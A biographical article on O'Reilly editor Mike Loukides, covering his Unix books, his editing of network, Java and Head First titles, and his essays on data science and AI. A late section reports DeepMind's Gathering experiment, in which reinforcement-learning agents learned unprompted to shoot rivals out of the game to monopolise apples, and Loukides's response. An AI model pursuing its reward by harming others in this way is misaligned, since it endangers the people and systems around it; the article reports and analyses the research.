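# Mike Loukides: a career in technical publishing at O'Reilly Media

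## Engineering, English literature and the Unix books, 1973 to 2002

Mike Loukides is a writer and editor on computing who has worked since about 1990 for O'Reilly Media, the technical publisher that Tim O'Reilly founded in 1978. Unix administrators in the 1990s knew him from his book *System Performance Tuning*. Readers today are more likely to come across his essays on data or artificial intelligence, usually on O'Reilly Radar, the company's online publication on new technology. In between, he edited many books by other people. The Enterprisers Project's *Mike Loukides*, a contributor's biography, describes them as books on "technical subjects that don't involve Windows programming".

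### Unix and the Nutshell Handbooks

Unix is a family of operating systems, the software that divides a computer's processor, memory and disks among running programs. It began at Bell Labs in 1969, and by the late 1980s it had split into rival lines, AT&T's System V and the University of California at Berkeley's BSD. Manufacturers such as Sun built their own versions on top of these. The same job could require different commands on different machines.

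Manufacturers supplied the manuals, and some paid outside firms like O'Reilly's to write them. But much of the useful software on Unix machines was free, and nobody was paying for manuals for it. In *Ten Years as a Publisher* (1997), Tim O'Reilly recalled that he and his colleagues began to document the free programs in slack periods because everyone else was ignoring them. Other computer publishers were busy with DOS, the operating system of the IBM PC. The first two booklets, *Learning the UNIX Operating System* and *Reading and Writing Termcap Entries* (a guide to terminal settings), went on sale at a New York trade show in October 1986. There were 100 copies of each, stapled, in plain brown covers.

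These were the beginnings of the Nutshell Handbooks. According to O'Reilly's *History & Company Overview from President Tim O'Reilly*, the early titles averaged 70 pages and aimed to give readers what they needed in as few pages as possible. The writers also felt free to say when software didn't work and to suggest workarounds, which readers wouldn't expect from a manufacturer's own manual. Publishing stayed a sideline until January 1988, when the firm showed some draft manuals at an MIT conference on the X Window System, the graphics layer for Unix, and a crowd mobbed the staff for copies. In *Industry Profile* (1993), Savetz called O'Reilly the leading publisher of books about Unix.

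### Cornell, Stanford and Multiflow

Loukides studied an unusual pair of subjects, electrical engineering and English literature. O'Reilly's author page, *Mike Loukides*, lists a bachelor's degree in the first and a doctorate in the second, but gives no universities or years. All more specific details come from The Org's *Mike Loukides*, a profile on a third-party website of company organisation charts. It lists him at Cornell from 1973 to 1978 for a B.S. in electrical engineering and a B.A. in English, at Stanford from 1978 to 1985 for doctoral study in English, and at Multiflow Computer from 1986 to 1990 as a documentation writer, before he moved to O'Reilly.

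The two accounts agree on the fields of study. The Org says only that he went on to "pursue" the doctorate, so the claim that he finished it comes from O'Reilly. The later dates fit other records, which show that Multiflow shut down in March 1990 and that O'Reilly published two books by Loukides that year. Only The Org gives the years for Cornell and Stanford.

Multiflow, near New Haven, Connecticut, built minisupercomputers. Their compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, worked out in advance which operations could run at the same time and packed them into one very long instruction. The first model could start seven operations on each clock tick, and the company sold about 125 machines. They ran Berkeley Unix, and most of the buyers were engineers with simulations to run. Anyone who wrote the documentation there would have spent those years explaining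 Unix to people who cared about speed and wanted to get back to their own work, and both of Loukides's 1990 books are for roughly that kind of reader.

### System Performance Tuning

In *System Performance Tuning* (1990), Loukides set out to explain how to make a computer do more work without buying more hardware. The book was part of the Nutshell series, but at 313 pages it was far longer than the earlier pamphlets.

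The book starts from the idea that programs compete for a few shared resources: the processor, the memory, and the disks and other devices that move data in and out. An administrator who doesn't understand that competition will fix a slowdown in one place and cause another somewhere else. Every adjustment involves a trade-off that the administrator has to understand. Loukides also included remedies other than tuning. Sometimes users need to learn a more efficient way of working, and sometimes the organisation has to buy a bigger machine. An administrator who has taken measurements will know which machine to buy.

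The chapters follow an order that a working administrator could copy. After monitoring, they cover managing the workload by switching off unneeded background programs, lowering the priority of heavy jobs and moving others to the night. They then cover memory, disks, the network and terminal lines, and finally rebuilding the kernel, the core of the operating system. Appendix B condenses the diagnosis into a strategy that starts with keeping records before anything goes wrong. When a problem occurs, the administrator checks memory first, then disks, the network and the terminals.

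Checking memory before disks makes sense because a shortage of memory looks like a disk problem. O'Reilly's *Memory*, the chapter Gian-Paolo Musumeci wrote for the second edition in 2002, explains the mechanism. When running programs need more memory than the machine has, the system starts paging, which means writing pieces of memory that programs have not used lately to disk and reading them back when a program needs them. If the shortage gets worse, the system swaps, moving whole programs to disk. Users have trouble telling this from an overloaded disk because in both cases the disk is busy, the processor is mostly idle, and they have to wait.

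The system's own statistics can be used to separate the two, and Loukides gave a section of his memory chapter to doing so with vmstat, a Unix command that prints a new row of figures every few seconds. *BayLISA2013 SystemsPerformanceBook* (2013), a set of slides comparing performance work in the 1990s and the 2010s, includes a sample of its output. In one row the first disk is handling 224 operations a second while the processor is idle 84 per cent of the time, which is consistent with either complaint. But page-outs, meaning pieces of memory written to disk, are at zero. So is the scan rate, which counts how many pages the kernel is inspecting in search of some to reclaim, and about 119 megabytes are free. The disk traffic must therefore be ordinary reading and writing of files. It is not necessarily slowing anyone down, and in this row no program is stuck waiting for the disk. If several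 were, row after row, the disk would be the bottleneck, and the remedies would be those in Loukides's fifth chapter, such as spreading busy files across several disks.

Now suppose the same 224 operations, but with free memory almost gone, a scan rate in the hundreds and page-outs in every row. Much of the disk's work is now the kernel moving memory out to disk and back. A faster disk would speed this up but wouldn't fix the memory shortage. The administrator should instead limit how much memory each program can use, shrink the kernel's tables, move a large job to the evening or buy memory. One bad row proves little because, as Linux Journal's *Monitoring Virtual Memory with vmstat* points out, the system can harmlessly move an idle program's memory to disk while another large job runs. Frequent, constant page-outs are the warning sign, because the machine can then spend more time managing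 memory than running programs.

Reviewers in 1991 liked the book. Stephan Chan in *CommUNIXations* called it a "must" for anyone who wanted a Unix system to run faster, and a reviewer in *Root Journal* wrote that tuning advice had previously been scattered through one or two administration books. In December, Dinah McNutt of *SunExpert* asked, "Everyone has a copy by now, right?" These extracts come from an O'Reilly press release promoting the second edition, so they were probably chosen because they were favorable. A more independent recommendation came from Stump (1991), a network administrator at Oregon State University, who told a fellow Sun user in a Usenet reply, *SUN unix performance tests anyone?*, that the book was well worth its $25.

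The book was still in the shops ten years later. Puryear (2001), in *Book Review*, describes finding a copy in a local bookstore and wondering whether the shop had forgotten to take it off the shelf. After several days' reading, he decided it still belonged there. He thought the methods in the memory, disk and network chapters were as relevant as ever, though not every detail was, and he liked that Loukides addressed the reader directly and didn't try to be funny. The kernel chapter had aged worst. Elsewhere, the book's age showed in how Loukides described System V Release 4, long established by 2001, as not yet on the market. Puryear closed by asking Tim O'Reilly and Loukides for a new edition.

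A new edition appeared seven months later, too soon for the review to have influenced it much. Musumeci, its lead author, explains in O'Reilly's *An Introduction to Performance Tuning* that he had meant to overhaul Loukides's "excellent but dated" book for modern machines. The project grew, and he decided that he was writing about two subjects, tuning an existing system and choosing what hardware to buy, and that both required a grounding in how computers are built. The new edition concentrates on Solaris (Sun's later Unix) and Linux, with new material on microprocessors, disk arrays and tuning program code.

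Loukides said in O'Reilly's release that the subject still mattered because processors had become fifty or more times faster in a decade while memory and disks had lagged far behind, so fast processors spent most of their time waiting for data. Musumeci's figures support his point about memory. In the early 1980s, a common memory chip took about 200 nanoseconds to return data, slightly less than one clock cycle of a typical microprocessor. Twenty years later, a clock cycle lasted about one nanosecond, but memory still took around 50. Loukides was also thinking of the recession, which had left managers who would once have bought a faster server with no budget for one.

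The 2002 text is best read as Musumeci's. He writes as "I" throughout, and he formulated the five principles at the front, though the "no free lunch" principle restates what Loukides had said about compromises. His best new example concerns measurement. Someone copies a 130-megabyte file over a network that should carry about 120 megabytes a second, and gets less than ten megabytes a second. Musumeci says the test probably measured how fast one machine could read the file from its disk or how fast the other could accept it, rather than the speed of the network.

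### Two books for programmers

*UNIX for FORTRAN Programmers* seems to have been the first of the two 1990 books to reach the shops, in September. FORTRAN was the standard language of scientific computing, and its users were often physicists or engineers who had learned it on another system. Loukides (1990) assumed some knowledge of FORTRAN but none of Unix or of C, the language used to write most of Unix. In 264 pages he covered the FORTRAN compiler, the shells (the programs that interpret typed commands) and tools such as make, which rebuilds a program after part of it changes, and RCS, which keeps track of successive versions. In its description, the publisher stresses that the book shows how each tool fits into developing a program, whereas a reference manual would cover the commands one at a time.

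Seven years later, Loukides did something similar for C programmers with Andy Oram. Their *Programming with GNU Software* (Loukides and Oram, 1997) introduced the free tools of the GNU project, which the Free Software Foundation had set up as an alternative to commercial Unix software. Britten's review in *Linux Journal* lists the Emacs editor, the C and C++ compilers, a debugger, a profiler that shows where a program spends its time, and, again, make and RCS. Britten found the book brief but thoroughly useful. Bramer (1998) was slightly less enthusiastic, giving it three stars and recommending it as a reference for professionals and computing students.

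### Unix Power Tools

*Unix Power Tools* is the best known of the books with Loukides's name on them, and the one in which it is hardest to tell what he wrote. Tim O'Reilly described its origins in the acknowledgments. Ron Petrusha, an editor at Bantam who had championed the Nutshell Handbooks in his earlier job at a book distributor, proposed that Bantam and O'Reilly's company publish a Unix book together. O'Reilly, Loukides and their colleague Dale Dougherty worked out an outline in a week or two. They expected to assemble the book quickly from tips in existing O'Reilly books, but none of them could find the time, and only Loukides got any writing done.

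Another colleague, Steve Talbott, rescued the project by insisting that the idea was too good to drop and bringing in Jerry Peek, whom the production department had recently hired to write, advise on Unix and build tools. After a full year of writing and collecting material, Peek had about 1,000 pages and was only half finished. He, O'Reilly and Loukides then spent a week in a conference room refining the outline and writing and cutting articles. Afterwards Peek continued the main work while the other two filled gaps, and Linda Mui joined near the end to document free utilities. Peek (2001) calls himself the lead author in *Jerry Peek*, and O'Reilly's account supports him. In the acknowledgments, O'Reilly thanked Loukides for helping when he had many other books to edit, and praised "his knack for putting important concepts in perspective".

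The book's form was unusual for 1993. O'Reilly was tired of Unix books that covered the utilities one chapter at a time, and wanted to show how to combine them. So the book consists of short numbered articles, most of which give a problem and its solution in a page or less. In the preface, O'Reilly and his co-authors told readers to start anywhere. Instead of defining every term, the articles have cross-references, some within the sentence and some in the margin, to explanations elsewhere in the book. O'Reilly called this "hypertext in print", and he had the idea before most people had seen a web page. The format suits readers who already know roughly what is wrong. Ellis (1998), in *UNIX Power Tools*, a review of the second edition, noted that it suits beginners much less, but otherwise recommended the book to anyone using Unix seriously.

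Peek did most of the work on that second edition, published in August 1997, in the summer between leaving O'Reilly and starting graduate school. The third, of October 2002, runs to 1,154 pages and has four new authors: Shelley Powers, Steven Champeon, Deborah Hooker and Joe Johnston. They revised well over half of the articles, according to O'Reilly, and extended the coverage of Linux, FreeBSD and Darwin, the Unix underneath Apple's Mac OS X. The chapters on the programming languages Perl and Python were new, as were the articles on Internet protocols and on protecting a machine from attack. *Unix Power Tools* explains that the newcomers kept the older work by Peek, O'Reilly and Loukides but edited it to bring it up to date.

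## Editing other people's books and becoming a vice president

While helping with *Unix Power Tools*, Loukides also edited other people's books. He was a technical editor, which at O'Reilly meant finding authors, helping them work out what a computer book should cover, and arranging for experts to check it.

Andy Oram gives the fullest description of the job in his online memoir. He wrote *Programming with GNU Software* with Loukides and edited books at the company from November 1992 until it laid him off in March 2020. The memoir is mostly about Oram's own books and mentions Loukides only occasionally, so it is good evidence of how the company worked but poor evidence of how Loukides spent his days. It also relies on Oram's memory, and Tim O'Reilly disputed some of it after reading it, including Oram's recollection that the company once fired all its marketing staff.

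### What an O'Reilly editor did

In *Closing the book*, his chapter on the company's strategy, Oram recalls that in the 1990s a single O'Reilly editor researched a field, found the author, worked up a proposal and outline, edited the drafts and stayed with the book through its marketing. Other publishers split this work between an acquisitions editor, who signs up authors, and a development editor, who works on the manuscript. O'Reilly's editors had to understand the subject to do all this. The handful there in 1992 could all run a Unix system and write some Perl, a language popular with administrators. Oram gives the example of Loukides, whose own Unix book even covered recompiling the operating system. In his 2001 company history, Tim O'Reilly wrote that he expected every editor to have written at least one successful book.

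The editors' work began with choosing subjects. About once a year, Tim O'Reilly brought the eight to ten editors together for a few packed days to agree on a direction. The company looked for subjects that nobody else had covered and published only one book on each, so it had no second title to fall back on if the first went wrong.

Between meetings, editors picked up ideas from programmers. In *Intellectual prosperity*, Oram calls networking a publisher's most urgent skill, ahead of editing. Around 2000, he started hearing that serious programmers were buying Macintoshes, which they had previously ignored. He attributed this to Apple's new operating system, which was based on Unix. Some subjects never became books. In the 1990s, CORBA, a standard for connecting programs across a network, attracted so much excitement that O'Reilly had its editors try to sign a book on it. Oram couldn't see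 how to make CORBA comprehensible, and it kept changing. Interest in it collapsed before they found an author.

Editors looked for authors on mailing lists and project websites, and sometimes authors came to them. Shishir Gundavaram was still a college student when he proposed a book on CGI, the mechanism that let a website respond to what a visitor typed into a form. Oram edited it, and it became one of the company's biggest hits, partly because it was the first book on the subject. To be accepted, a proposal also had to look viable in a spreadsheet of expected costs and earnings.

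When chapters arrived, Oram often began with general comments and left the text alone. He then asked for the author's files and edited more intensively, sometimes adding a linking paragraph. He thought an editor should ask basic questions, such as what the reader knows by this point and whether the information they need is here. By his account, he pointed out missing information and muddled explanations in Robin Nixon's 2009 book on web programming, but he credited Nixon with the idea that put the book at the top of its category for years. Nixon included JavaScript, which runs in the visitor's browser, when rival books covered only the tools that run on the server. Karl Fogel, whom Oram edited at O'Reilly, however, wrote that Oram suggested many of his book's topics and had a rare gift for knowing what a writer meant to say.

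Several editors and reviewers wanted to fix *Programming Perl*, which Oram considered disorganised. Tim O'Reilly overruled them because he liked the voice of Larry Wall, the inventor of Perl, and readers loved the book.

Technical review meant sending the draft to people who knew the subject better than the editor did. In *Life on the raw*, a short account of his career, Oram described O'Reilly's editors as "unusually involved" in this stage. In the acknowledgments to the second edition of O'Reilly's *TCP/IP Network Administration*, Craig Hunt credits two specialists with advice on the mail program sendmail, two on the Domain Name System, one on the automatic assignment of network addresses and three on security. Jeff Sedayao reviewed the whole book and suggested improvements to almost every chapter. Some of these advisers, including Cricket Liu and Paul Albitz, wrote O'Reilly books themselves,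 so the company could have one of its authors check another's work. When O'Reilly later sold unfinished chapters online, Oram never saw a helpful technical comment from a reader, only reports of typing errors.

Oram found deadlines the hardest part. In *Opening the book*, he explains that bookshops wanted a release date three months ahead, and Barnes & Noble once wanted six. Production alone took three or four months, so he had to promise a date before the author had finished writing. Some shops cancelled their orders if the book was a month late, and nobody was ready to sell it a month early. He usually had about 20 books under way, and about six came out each year.

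For a time the company paid its editors royalties of up to four per cent of a book's profits, before it moved them to an ordinary bonus scheme. It also became less common for one editor to stay with a book throughout. In the late 2010s, Oram inherited a networking book from a series of junior editors who had each given the authors different advice. He had started writing whole chapters himself when his manager, Rachel Roumeliotis, told him that this wasn't his job and ended the project. Some books still had one editor throughout. The editors of one essay collection thanked Mary Treseler of O'Reilly for helping to find contributors, organising the review and overseeing production.

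### The Whole Internet and other network books

The best-known book Loukides edited is *The Whole Internet User's Guide & Catalog* (1992), by Ed Krol of the University of Illinois. Using the Internet then meant learning a different program for each service, such as email, file transfer, discussion groups and Gopher, a system of menus for finding documents. Krol wrote for people who wanted to use these services without becoming engineers. In the third chapter, *How the Internet Works*, Krol (1992) promises "a maximum amount of handwaving" and no sentences about how many bits a field has. Late in the project, someone decided to add a chapter on a then-obscure service called the World Wide Web.

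Two other publishers brought out Internet guides at about the same time, but Krol's was the one that became popular. It also led O'Reilly's editors to decide, at a meeting soon afterwards, to publish more books about the Internet, which Oram insists was not an obvious decision at the time. The company turned Krol's catalogue of Internet services into a website, the Global Network Navigator. Tim O'Reilly called it the first web portal and the first site supported by advertising, and recalled that his staff struggled to find 300 websites to put in it. He later sold it to America Online. The New York Public Library eventually named the book one of its Books of the Century, the award Krol is proudest of, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Ed Krol's 'Whole Internet' is a 'Book of the Century'* (2019). Oram misremembers it as an honour from the *New York Times*.

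Oram writes that Loukides "edited and drove to fame" Krol's book, but he doesn't explain how. That makes it hard to separate Loukides's contribution from Krol's, or from the luck of publishing just as people were buying modems.

Hunt's *TCP/IP Network Administration* is a guide to running networks that use TCP/IP, the rules computers on the Internet use to exchange data. He thanked Loukides for keeping him pointed in the right direction when his enthusiasm faded. In the second edition, Hunt still called Loukides "my editor", although Gigi Estabrook had done the "very hectic job", as Hunt described it, of editing that edition.

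Æleen Frisch thanked Loukides for similar help with *Essential System Administration*, a guide to running Unix and Linux machines. Loukides was one of seven technical reviewers of the first edition, and by the third, in 2002, he was her editor. O'Reilly's *New Edition of "Essential System Administration" Covers All the Fundamentals* (2002) describes administration as a potentially lonely job, in which someone has to be accessible to users while keeping authority over them. Loukides's own tuning book had a similar readership. Frisch admitted in her acknowledgments that she had at times slipped into writing a different book instead of revising the old one, which had delayed her. She credited Loukides's "support and guidance" with getting the edition finished. Authors rarely criticize their editors in print, so the praise itself is weak evidence. But Hunt and Frisch both thanked him for keeping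 them going, which fits Oram's complaint that the hard part was getting books done.

Loukides is also listed as editor on the copyright page of O'Reilly's *DNS and BIND, 5th Edition* (2009), the online version of a book first issued in May 2006. The page establishes only that he edited this edition. The Domain Name System, or DNS, translates the names people type into the numbers computers use to find each other, and BIND is a widely used program for running it. In *DNS and BIND, 5th Edition*, Liu and Albitz (2006) compare memorising ten Internet addresses to memorising ten random phone numbers with random area codes. Email and web browsers depend on DNS. Most people who use them scarcely think about it, as O'Reilly (2006) pointed out in announcing the edition, but administrators have to. CircleID, a website about Internet infrastructure, noted that the book was often called the bible of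 DNS. The fifth edition added newer topics such as domain names in other alphabets and SPF, a way of checking which machines may send mail for a domain.

### Java and Head First

In the mid-1990s Loukides also became series editor for O'Reilly's books on Java, a programming language that Sun released in 1995. Patrick Niemeyer and Joshua Peck wrote one of the early ones, *Exploring Java*, on an increasingly rushed schedule. In the acknowledgments, they thanked Loukides for the "endless patience and experience" that got them through the difficult parts, and said readers had the book so soon largely because of him and Paula Ferguson. The book's successor, *Learning Java*, repeated the thanks to Loukides and has since reached at least a fifth edition.

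A series editor did not necessarily edit each manuscript. In O'Reilly's *Acknowledgments* for *Java Language Reference*, the author thanked Loukides for suggestions about the content but credited Ferguson with the long hours of editing. Niemeyer and Peck likewise praised Ferguson for getting their text into its final form. In O'Reilly's *Acknowledgments* for a book on Java's toolkit for windows and buttons, the author thanked Loukides as series editor. Loukides seems to have looked after the Java series while Ferguson did much of the detailed editing, which doesn't quite match Oram's picture of one editor who did everything.

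Loukides's role in *Head First Java* is clearer, because the copyright page lists him as editor (Sierra and Bates, 2005). Kathy Sierra and Bert Bates were new to O'Reilly when they proposed a book that would teach programming with puzzles, games, quizzes and pictures. The copyright page dates the first edition to May 2003 and the second to February 2005.

Sierra and Bates argue in O'Reilly's *How to Use This Book* that the brain filters out whatever seems routine, including dry technical manuals. They say repetition eventually gets material past the filter, but novelty and emotion work faster. So they put words inside the pictures that the words describe, which makes the reader work out how the two relate. They wrote in a conversational style because, they say, people pay more attention when they feel they have to hold up their end of a conversation. They also repeated ideas in different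 forms and set more than 50 exercises. They left a lot out, and the book is no use as a reference. The reader has to start at the beginning. Sierra and Bates cite "studies" for some of this without naming any, so their introduction is better as an explanation of the design than as proof that it works. O'Reilly made the same case to buyers in *Head First Java, Second Edition* (2005), saying that the brain "craves novelty".

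The format was awkward for the company. Oram recalls that new authors had to complete a gruelling boot camp to learn Sierra's method, and that artists and production staff needed a separate process for these books. The books also needed far more pages than an ordinary programming book to cover the same material. But they sold well enough to justify the trouble, and he thinks they redefined what a computer book could look like.

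In the second edition, Sierra and Bates gave their "biggest thanks" to Loukides for taking a chance on the idea and helping to shape it into a book and then a series. By then there were five Head First books, and they said he had been with them all the way. This acknowledgment is the strongest evidence of what Loukides contributed as an editor, because it comes from the authors and concerns the form of the books as well as their completion. In the third edition they thanked him again for years of support, along with Laura Baldwin, who had become O'Reilly's chief executive. Other editors had by then taken over getting the new edition out.

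Loukides added Java books to his list and kept editing books on older subjects. He was editing Frisch's guide to Unix the year before *Head First Java* appeared, and *DNS and BIND* came out the year after the Java book's second edition.

### Vice president

Loukides later became O'Reilly's Vice President of Content Strategy, though the exact date is unclear. The only dated clue is from Project Syndicate, which published an article on AI and copyright by Loukides and Tim O'Reilly on 8 December 2023 and gives him that title on its author page. The Enterprisers Project gives him the same title in an undated biography, which must be from 2018 or later because it mentions *Ethics and Data Science*, which he co-wrote that year.

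Three more biographies, all undated, give his title as Vice President of Emerging Tech Content instead. The one on Dataversity's website describes him as "particularly interested" in programming languages, Unix and AI at O'Reilly. Techstrong.ai's adds that he has edited many books for O'Reilly, and SecurityInfoWatch's lists "what passes for Unix these days" among his interests there. Websites often keep contributors' biographies long after they go out of date, so these pages can't show when his title changed, and even the Project Syndicate page may have used an old description.

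The biographies don't describe what either post involved, such as whether he managed other editors or had a budget, but they mention his recent writing on data, AI, ethics and the future of programming. He wrote a great deal as a vice president. O'Reilly's list of his Radar articles has 34 pieces for 2024 alone, including 12 monthly digests of technology news and an article written with Baldwin.

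## From data science to data ethics, 2010 to 2018

In June 2010 O'Reilly published Loukides's essay "What Is Data Science?" on Radar. He had spent twenty years on books about Unix, networks and programming languages, and the essay explained a kind of work that companies such as Facebook and LinkedIn had only recently named.

### "What Is Data Science?"

Loukides reserved the term "data science" for work that leads to a "data product", an application that gets its value from the data itself and creates more data as people use it. Amazon's recommendations qualify because they depend on records of what customers searched for and bought, and each new purchase adds to those records. He didn't count simply having a database behind a website and exchanging data with banks and card processors, which almost any online shop does.

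His first example was CDDB, a database that identified music CDs so that the track titles would appear when someone copied a CD to a computer. Recognising music from its sound was a very difficult problem in 2010, and CDDB's developers avoided it by using the lengths of the tracks. If an album has ten tracks, each between two and five minutes long, each track has about 180 possible lengths to the nearest second. That gives 180^10 possible sequences, or more than 10^22, so two albums are very unlikely to match by accident. Apple's iTunes would read the lengths, send them to CDDB and get the titles back. If CDDB had no match, the owner could type the titles in, and the next person with that CD would receive them.

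This also meant that typing mistakes carried over into the titles. A year later Loukides still praised the method but called the quality of CDDB's data "atrocious", citing songs credited to John "Lennnon".

Google's search engine was another of his examples. Earlier search engines had relied on the text of a page. Google also counted the links pointing to the page, which people had made for their own reasons, and treated them as evidence that it was worth reading.

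Much of the essay is about the skills needed to build such things. Data found "in the wild" is often messy, so the first job is to make it usable, with anything from machine learning libraries to awk, a Unix text-processing tool from the 1970s. Sometimes it is cheaper to hire people. Roger Magoulas, who ran O'Reilly's data analysis group, wanted to separate Apple's job advertisements from those of apple growers. Loukides worked out that having people classify 10,000 advertisements at a cent each through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, would cost $100.

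Data scientists also needed to handle collections too large for ordinary databases, plot data to see what was wrong with it, and test whether a pattern was real. DJ Patil, then chief scientist at LinkedIn, told Loukides that physicists often did the job best, because they were used to getting the most out of expensive, imperfect data. Loukides added entrepreneurship to these skills, since nobody yet knew what most of the products would be.

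Loukides doesn't seem to have published an explanation of why he took up the subject. The nearest thing is a line in his World Economic Forum biography saying he had lately been "fooling around with data and data analysis". The essay gives better clues. Tim O'Reilly had been calling data "the next Intel Inside" since about 2005, and Magoulas's group was already combining the company's sales figures with data from Amazon and Nielsen BookScan. Loukides was also talking to Patil and to Hilary Mason, a data scientist at the link-shortening company bit.ly. Eight years later the three of them wrote a book on ethics.

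Goldenson (2010), in *Data this and data that*, a post for a Harvard library group, liked the way the essay began with a layperson's introduction and soon got to practicalities. Nathan Yau, who has a doctorate in statistics, reviewed it on his blog FlowingData the week it came out. He called it a good read but complained that it treated statisticians like "actuarial drones". Loukides had contrasted data science with an older kind of statistics, which he pictured as the work of "actuaries in business suits" doing obscure but fairly routine analysis. Yau thought data science was simply what well-rounded statisticians did.

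The sentence is a caricature, and Yau was right to object to it. But later in the essay, Loukides admits that he hasn't stressed statistics and defends it as a basic skill that machine learning doesn't replace. His example is an advertisement that produces two per cent more sales than another. If equal numbers of people saw both, and one led to 1,000 sales and the other to 1,020, the difference of 20 would mean very little, because the standard deviation of the difference due to chance alone is about 45. One of Yau's readers replied that this part of the essay made up for the jab.

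Loukides had the better case that gathering and cleaning data, and building products from it, were not already part of statistics. Alvarado's history of the term, *Data Science from 1963 to 2012* (2023), quotes Yau himself in 2009 describing data scientists as "people who can do it all", with skills from computer science and graphic design as well as statistics. In 2013 three presidents of the American Statistical Association conceded that data science went far beyond their profession's traditional activities, though other statisticians continued to claim the field as their own.

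Alvarado finds the phrase "data science" in use as early as 1963, when the US Air Force set up a Data Sciences Laboratory. Its researchers worked on large volumes of noisy signals and on what they already called artificial intelligence. Patil and Jeff Hammerbacher of Facebook began calling their staff data scientists around 2008. *Harvard Business Review* later said they had coined the term, a claim Alvarado calls "obviously false".

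He credits Loukides more narrowly with combining the elements of data science in the new concept of the data product. He also says that O'Reilly's essays helped to codify a definition others had developed, including in two blog posts of September 2010. He dates "What Is Data Science?" to 2011, but Goldenson had linked to it in August 2010, at an address containing the date June 2010, so Loukides couldn't have drawn on either post.

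Not everyone used the phrase "data product" in Loukides's sense. Gong (2013), in *Definition wanted*, found companies using it for bundles of data they sold, and complained that the term appeared on O'Reilly's pages without a clear definition. The complaint is reasonable for the two later O'Reilly essays he linked to, but the 2010 essay did define the term. A later O'Reilly textbook chapter, *The Age of the Data Product*, credited Loukides with distinguishing a data product from an ordinary application that happens to use a database.

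### Data the user doesn't see

By September 2011, Loukides thought many data products still showed people too much data. *The evolution of data products* (Loukides, 2011) called these products "overt" and gave as examples iTunes, which presented a music collection as something close to a spreadsheet, and LinkedIn's list of people the user might know. He expected more "covert" products, which would use data to get a result without showing it. Ford, for instance, was experimenting with predicting where a driver was going so that a hybrid car could use its engine more efficiently, and the driver would see only a lower fuel bill.

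The most persuasive case came from a hospital project by IBM and a Canadian university. Monitors measured premature babies' vital signs every few milliseconds, but the hospital condensed the readings into a single figure that staff checked once or twice an hour. By analysing the full stream, the researchers could detect life-threatening infections up to 24 hours before a person would notice symptoms. Nurses couldn't have read the raw numbers, and the summaries left out the detail that made early detection possible, so they needed a warning that a baby was about to get sicker.

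Loukides noticed that covert products usually collected their data out of sight too. He thought they had to, since nobody would want to type a driving history into a self-driving car. He worried that personalised software that recommended only what people already liked would narrow their reading and their politics. He compared the result to E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine supplies every comfort until it breaks down. He wanted products that helped people discover things they wouldn't have looked for. But he didn't ask whether people had agreed to the hidden data collection, a question that became central to his writing on ethics.

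In *Designing great data products* (2012), Howard, Zwemer and Loukides complained that many data products only made predictions. They said designers should first ask what action a prediction is meant to produce.

### First essays on artificial intelligence

Loukides's first long essay on AI, *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, appeared on 29 June 2016, according to the byline reproduced in Eponymous Pickle's *What is AI?* (2016). He wrote it with Ben Lorica, a data scientist at O'Reilly, three months after DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. Loukides and Lorica were impressed by AlphaGo but pointed out that it couldn't play chess. They thought the same general approach could probably master both games, and in December 2017 DeepMind showed with AlphaZero that it could. In their view, a general intelligence would need more than a collection of such skills. A self-driving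 car with an added chess program and restaurant guide still couldn't combine its abilities to deal with something new.

They expected AI to be more useful as an assistant than as a replacement for human judgment. Their example was satellite navigation, which recommends a route and finds another when the driver ignores it. They thought general intelligence was more than ten years away, and possibly much further.

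Loukides and Lorica argued that people who fear a superintelligent machine are mostly imagining a human tyrant with unlimited power. The failures they cited also had human causes. Users had taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat racist remarks, and Google's photo software had labelled a black couple as gorillas after poor testing and training on too few pictures of black people. They wanted developers to choose training data more carefully and audit their algorithms. They also wanted research done in public, because they expected military sponsors to produce mostly military uses. This is a good account of the failures of 2016, but it barely covers the risk of a capable system pursuing a goal in a way nobody taught it.

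That question came up the following February, when newspapers reported on a DeepMind experiment. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had put two software agents in a grid world called Gathering. An agent earned one point for each apple it collected, and a new apple grew in the same place after a delay. The agents could also fire a beam. Two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while, which earned no points but left the shooter alone with the apples.

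The researchers gave the agents no examples of play. Each agent used a neural network to estimate the long-term reward from every available action, and adjusted its estimates after seeing the results. The agents acted at random at first, and later usually chose the action with the highest estimate. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit removed a player, and measured how often the agents fired after 40 million steps of training. Agents fired more often when apples were scarce or a hit removed a rival for a long time.

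To check that this was a real social dilemma, the researchers matched aggressive agents against peaceful ones. The scores had the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked. In a second game, Wolfpack, both hunters earned a reward if they were close together when one caught the prey. A larger shared reward led to more cooperation.

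Loukides (2017) wrote in *Artificial intelligence* that we learn "nothing at all" from the apple game. If the rules allow shooting, he wrote, nobody should be surprised when a program shoots, and there is no reason to expect it to invent a moral law against shooting. He advised developers, "Don't give your AIs guns." He guessed that humans would fire more readily than the program, which would shoot only when that helped it win.

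Loukides was right about the more excited coverage. TechCentral's *When our robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us* (2017), a Bloomberg story, also quoted Leibo explaining that the agents had no short-term memory and couldn't infer anything about each other's intentions. They weren't plotting. But "nothing at all" goes too far, because Leibo and colleagues were studying the conditions under which agents become aggressive and found that scarcity was one. Loukides's guess that a program shoots only when it benefits from shooting is close to what they measured.

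The experiment also complicates his claim that machines "only learn what we tell them to learn". DeepMind's researchers chose the rules and rewarded the agents for collecting apples, but never for shooting. The agents learned on their own that shooting could help them collect more apples. Removing the beam would solve the problem in a game, but this is harder to do with a system whose useful abilities can also cause harm. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version of Gathering to study strategies produced by large language models.

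### Ethics and Data Science

The World Economic Forum republished the apple-game essay and also carried Loukides's pieces on AI ethics and face recognition. In July 2018 he published a longer work on ethics, the free 39-page book *Ethics + Data Science*, with Mason and Patil, who had been the first US Chief Data Scientist. Patil (2018) wrote in it that Loukides had edited all their books and that they had "finally convinced" him to be a co-author. Patil also called the book a "0.1 release" that they expected to revise. O'Reilly ran much of the same material as essays on Radar.

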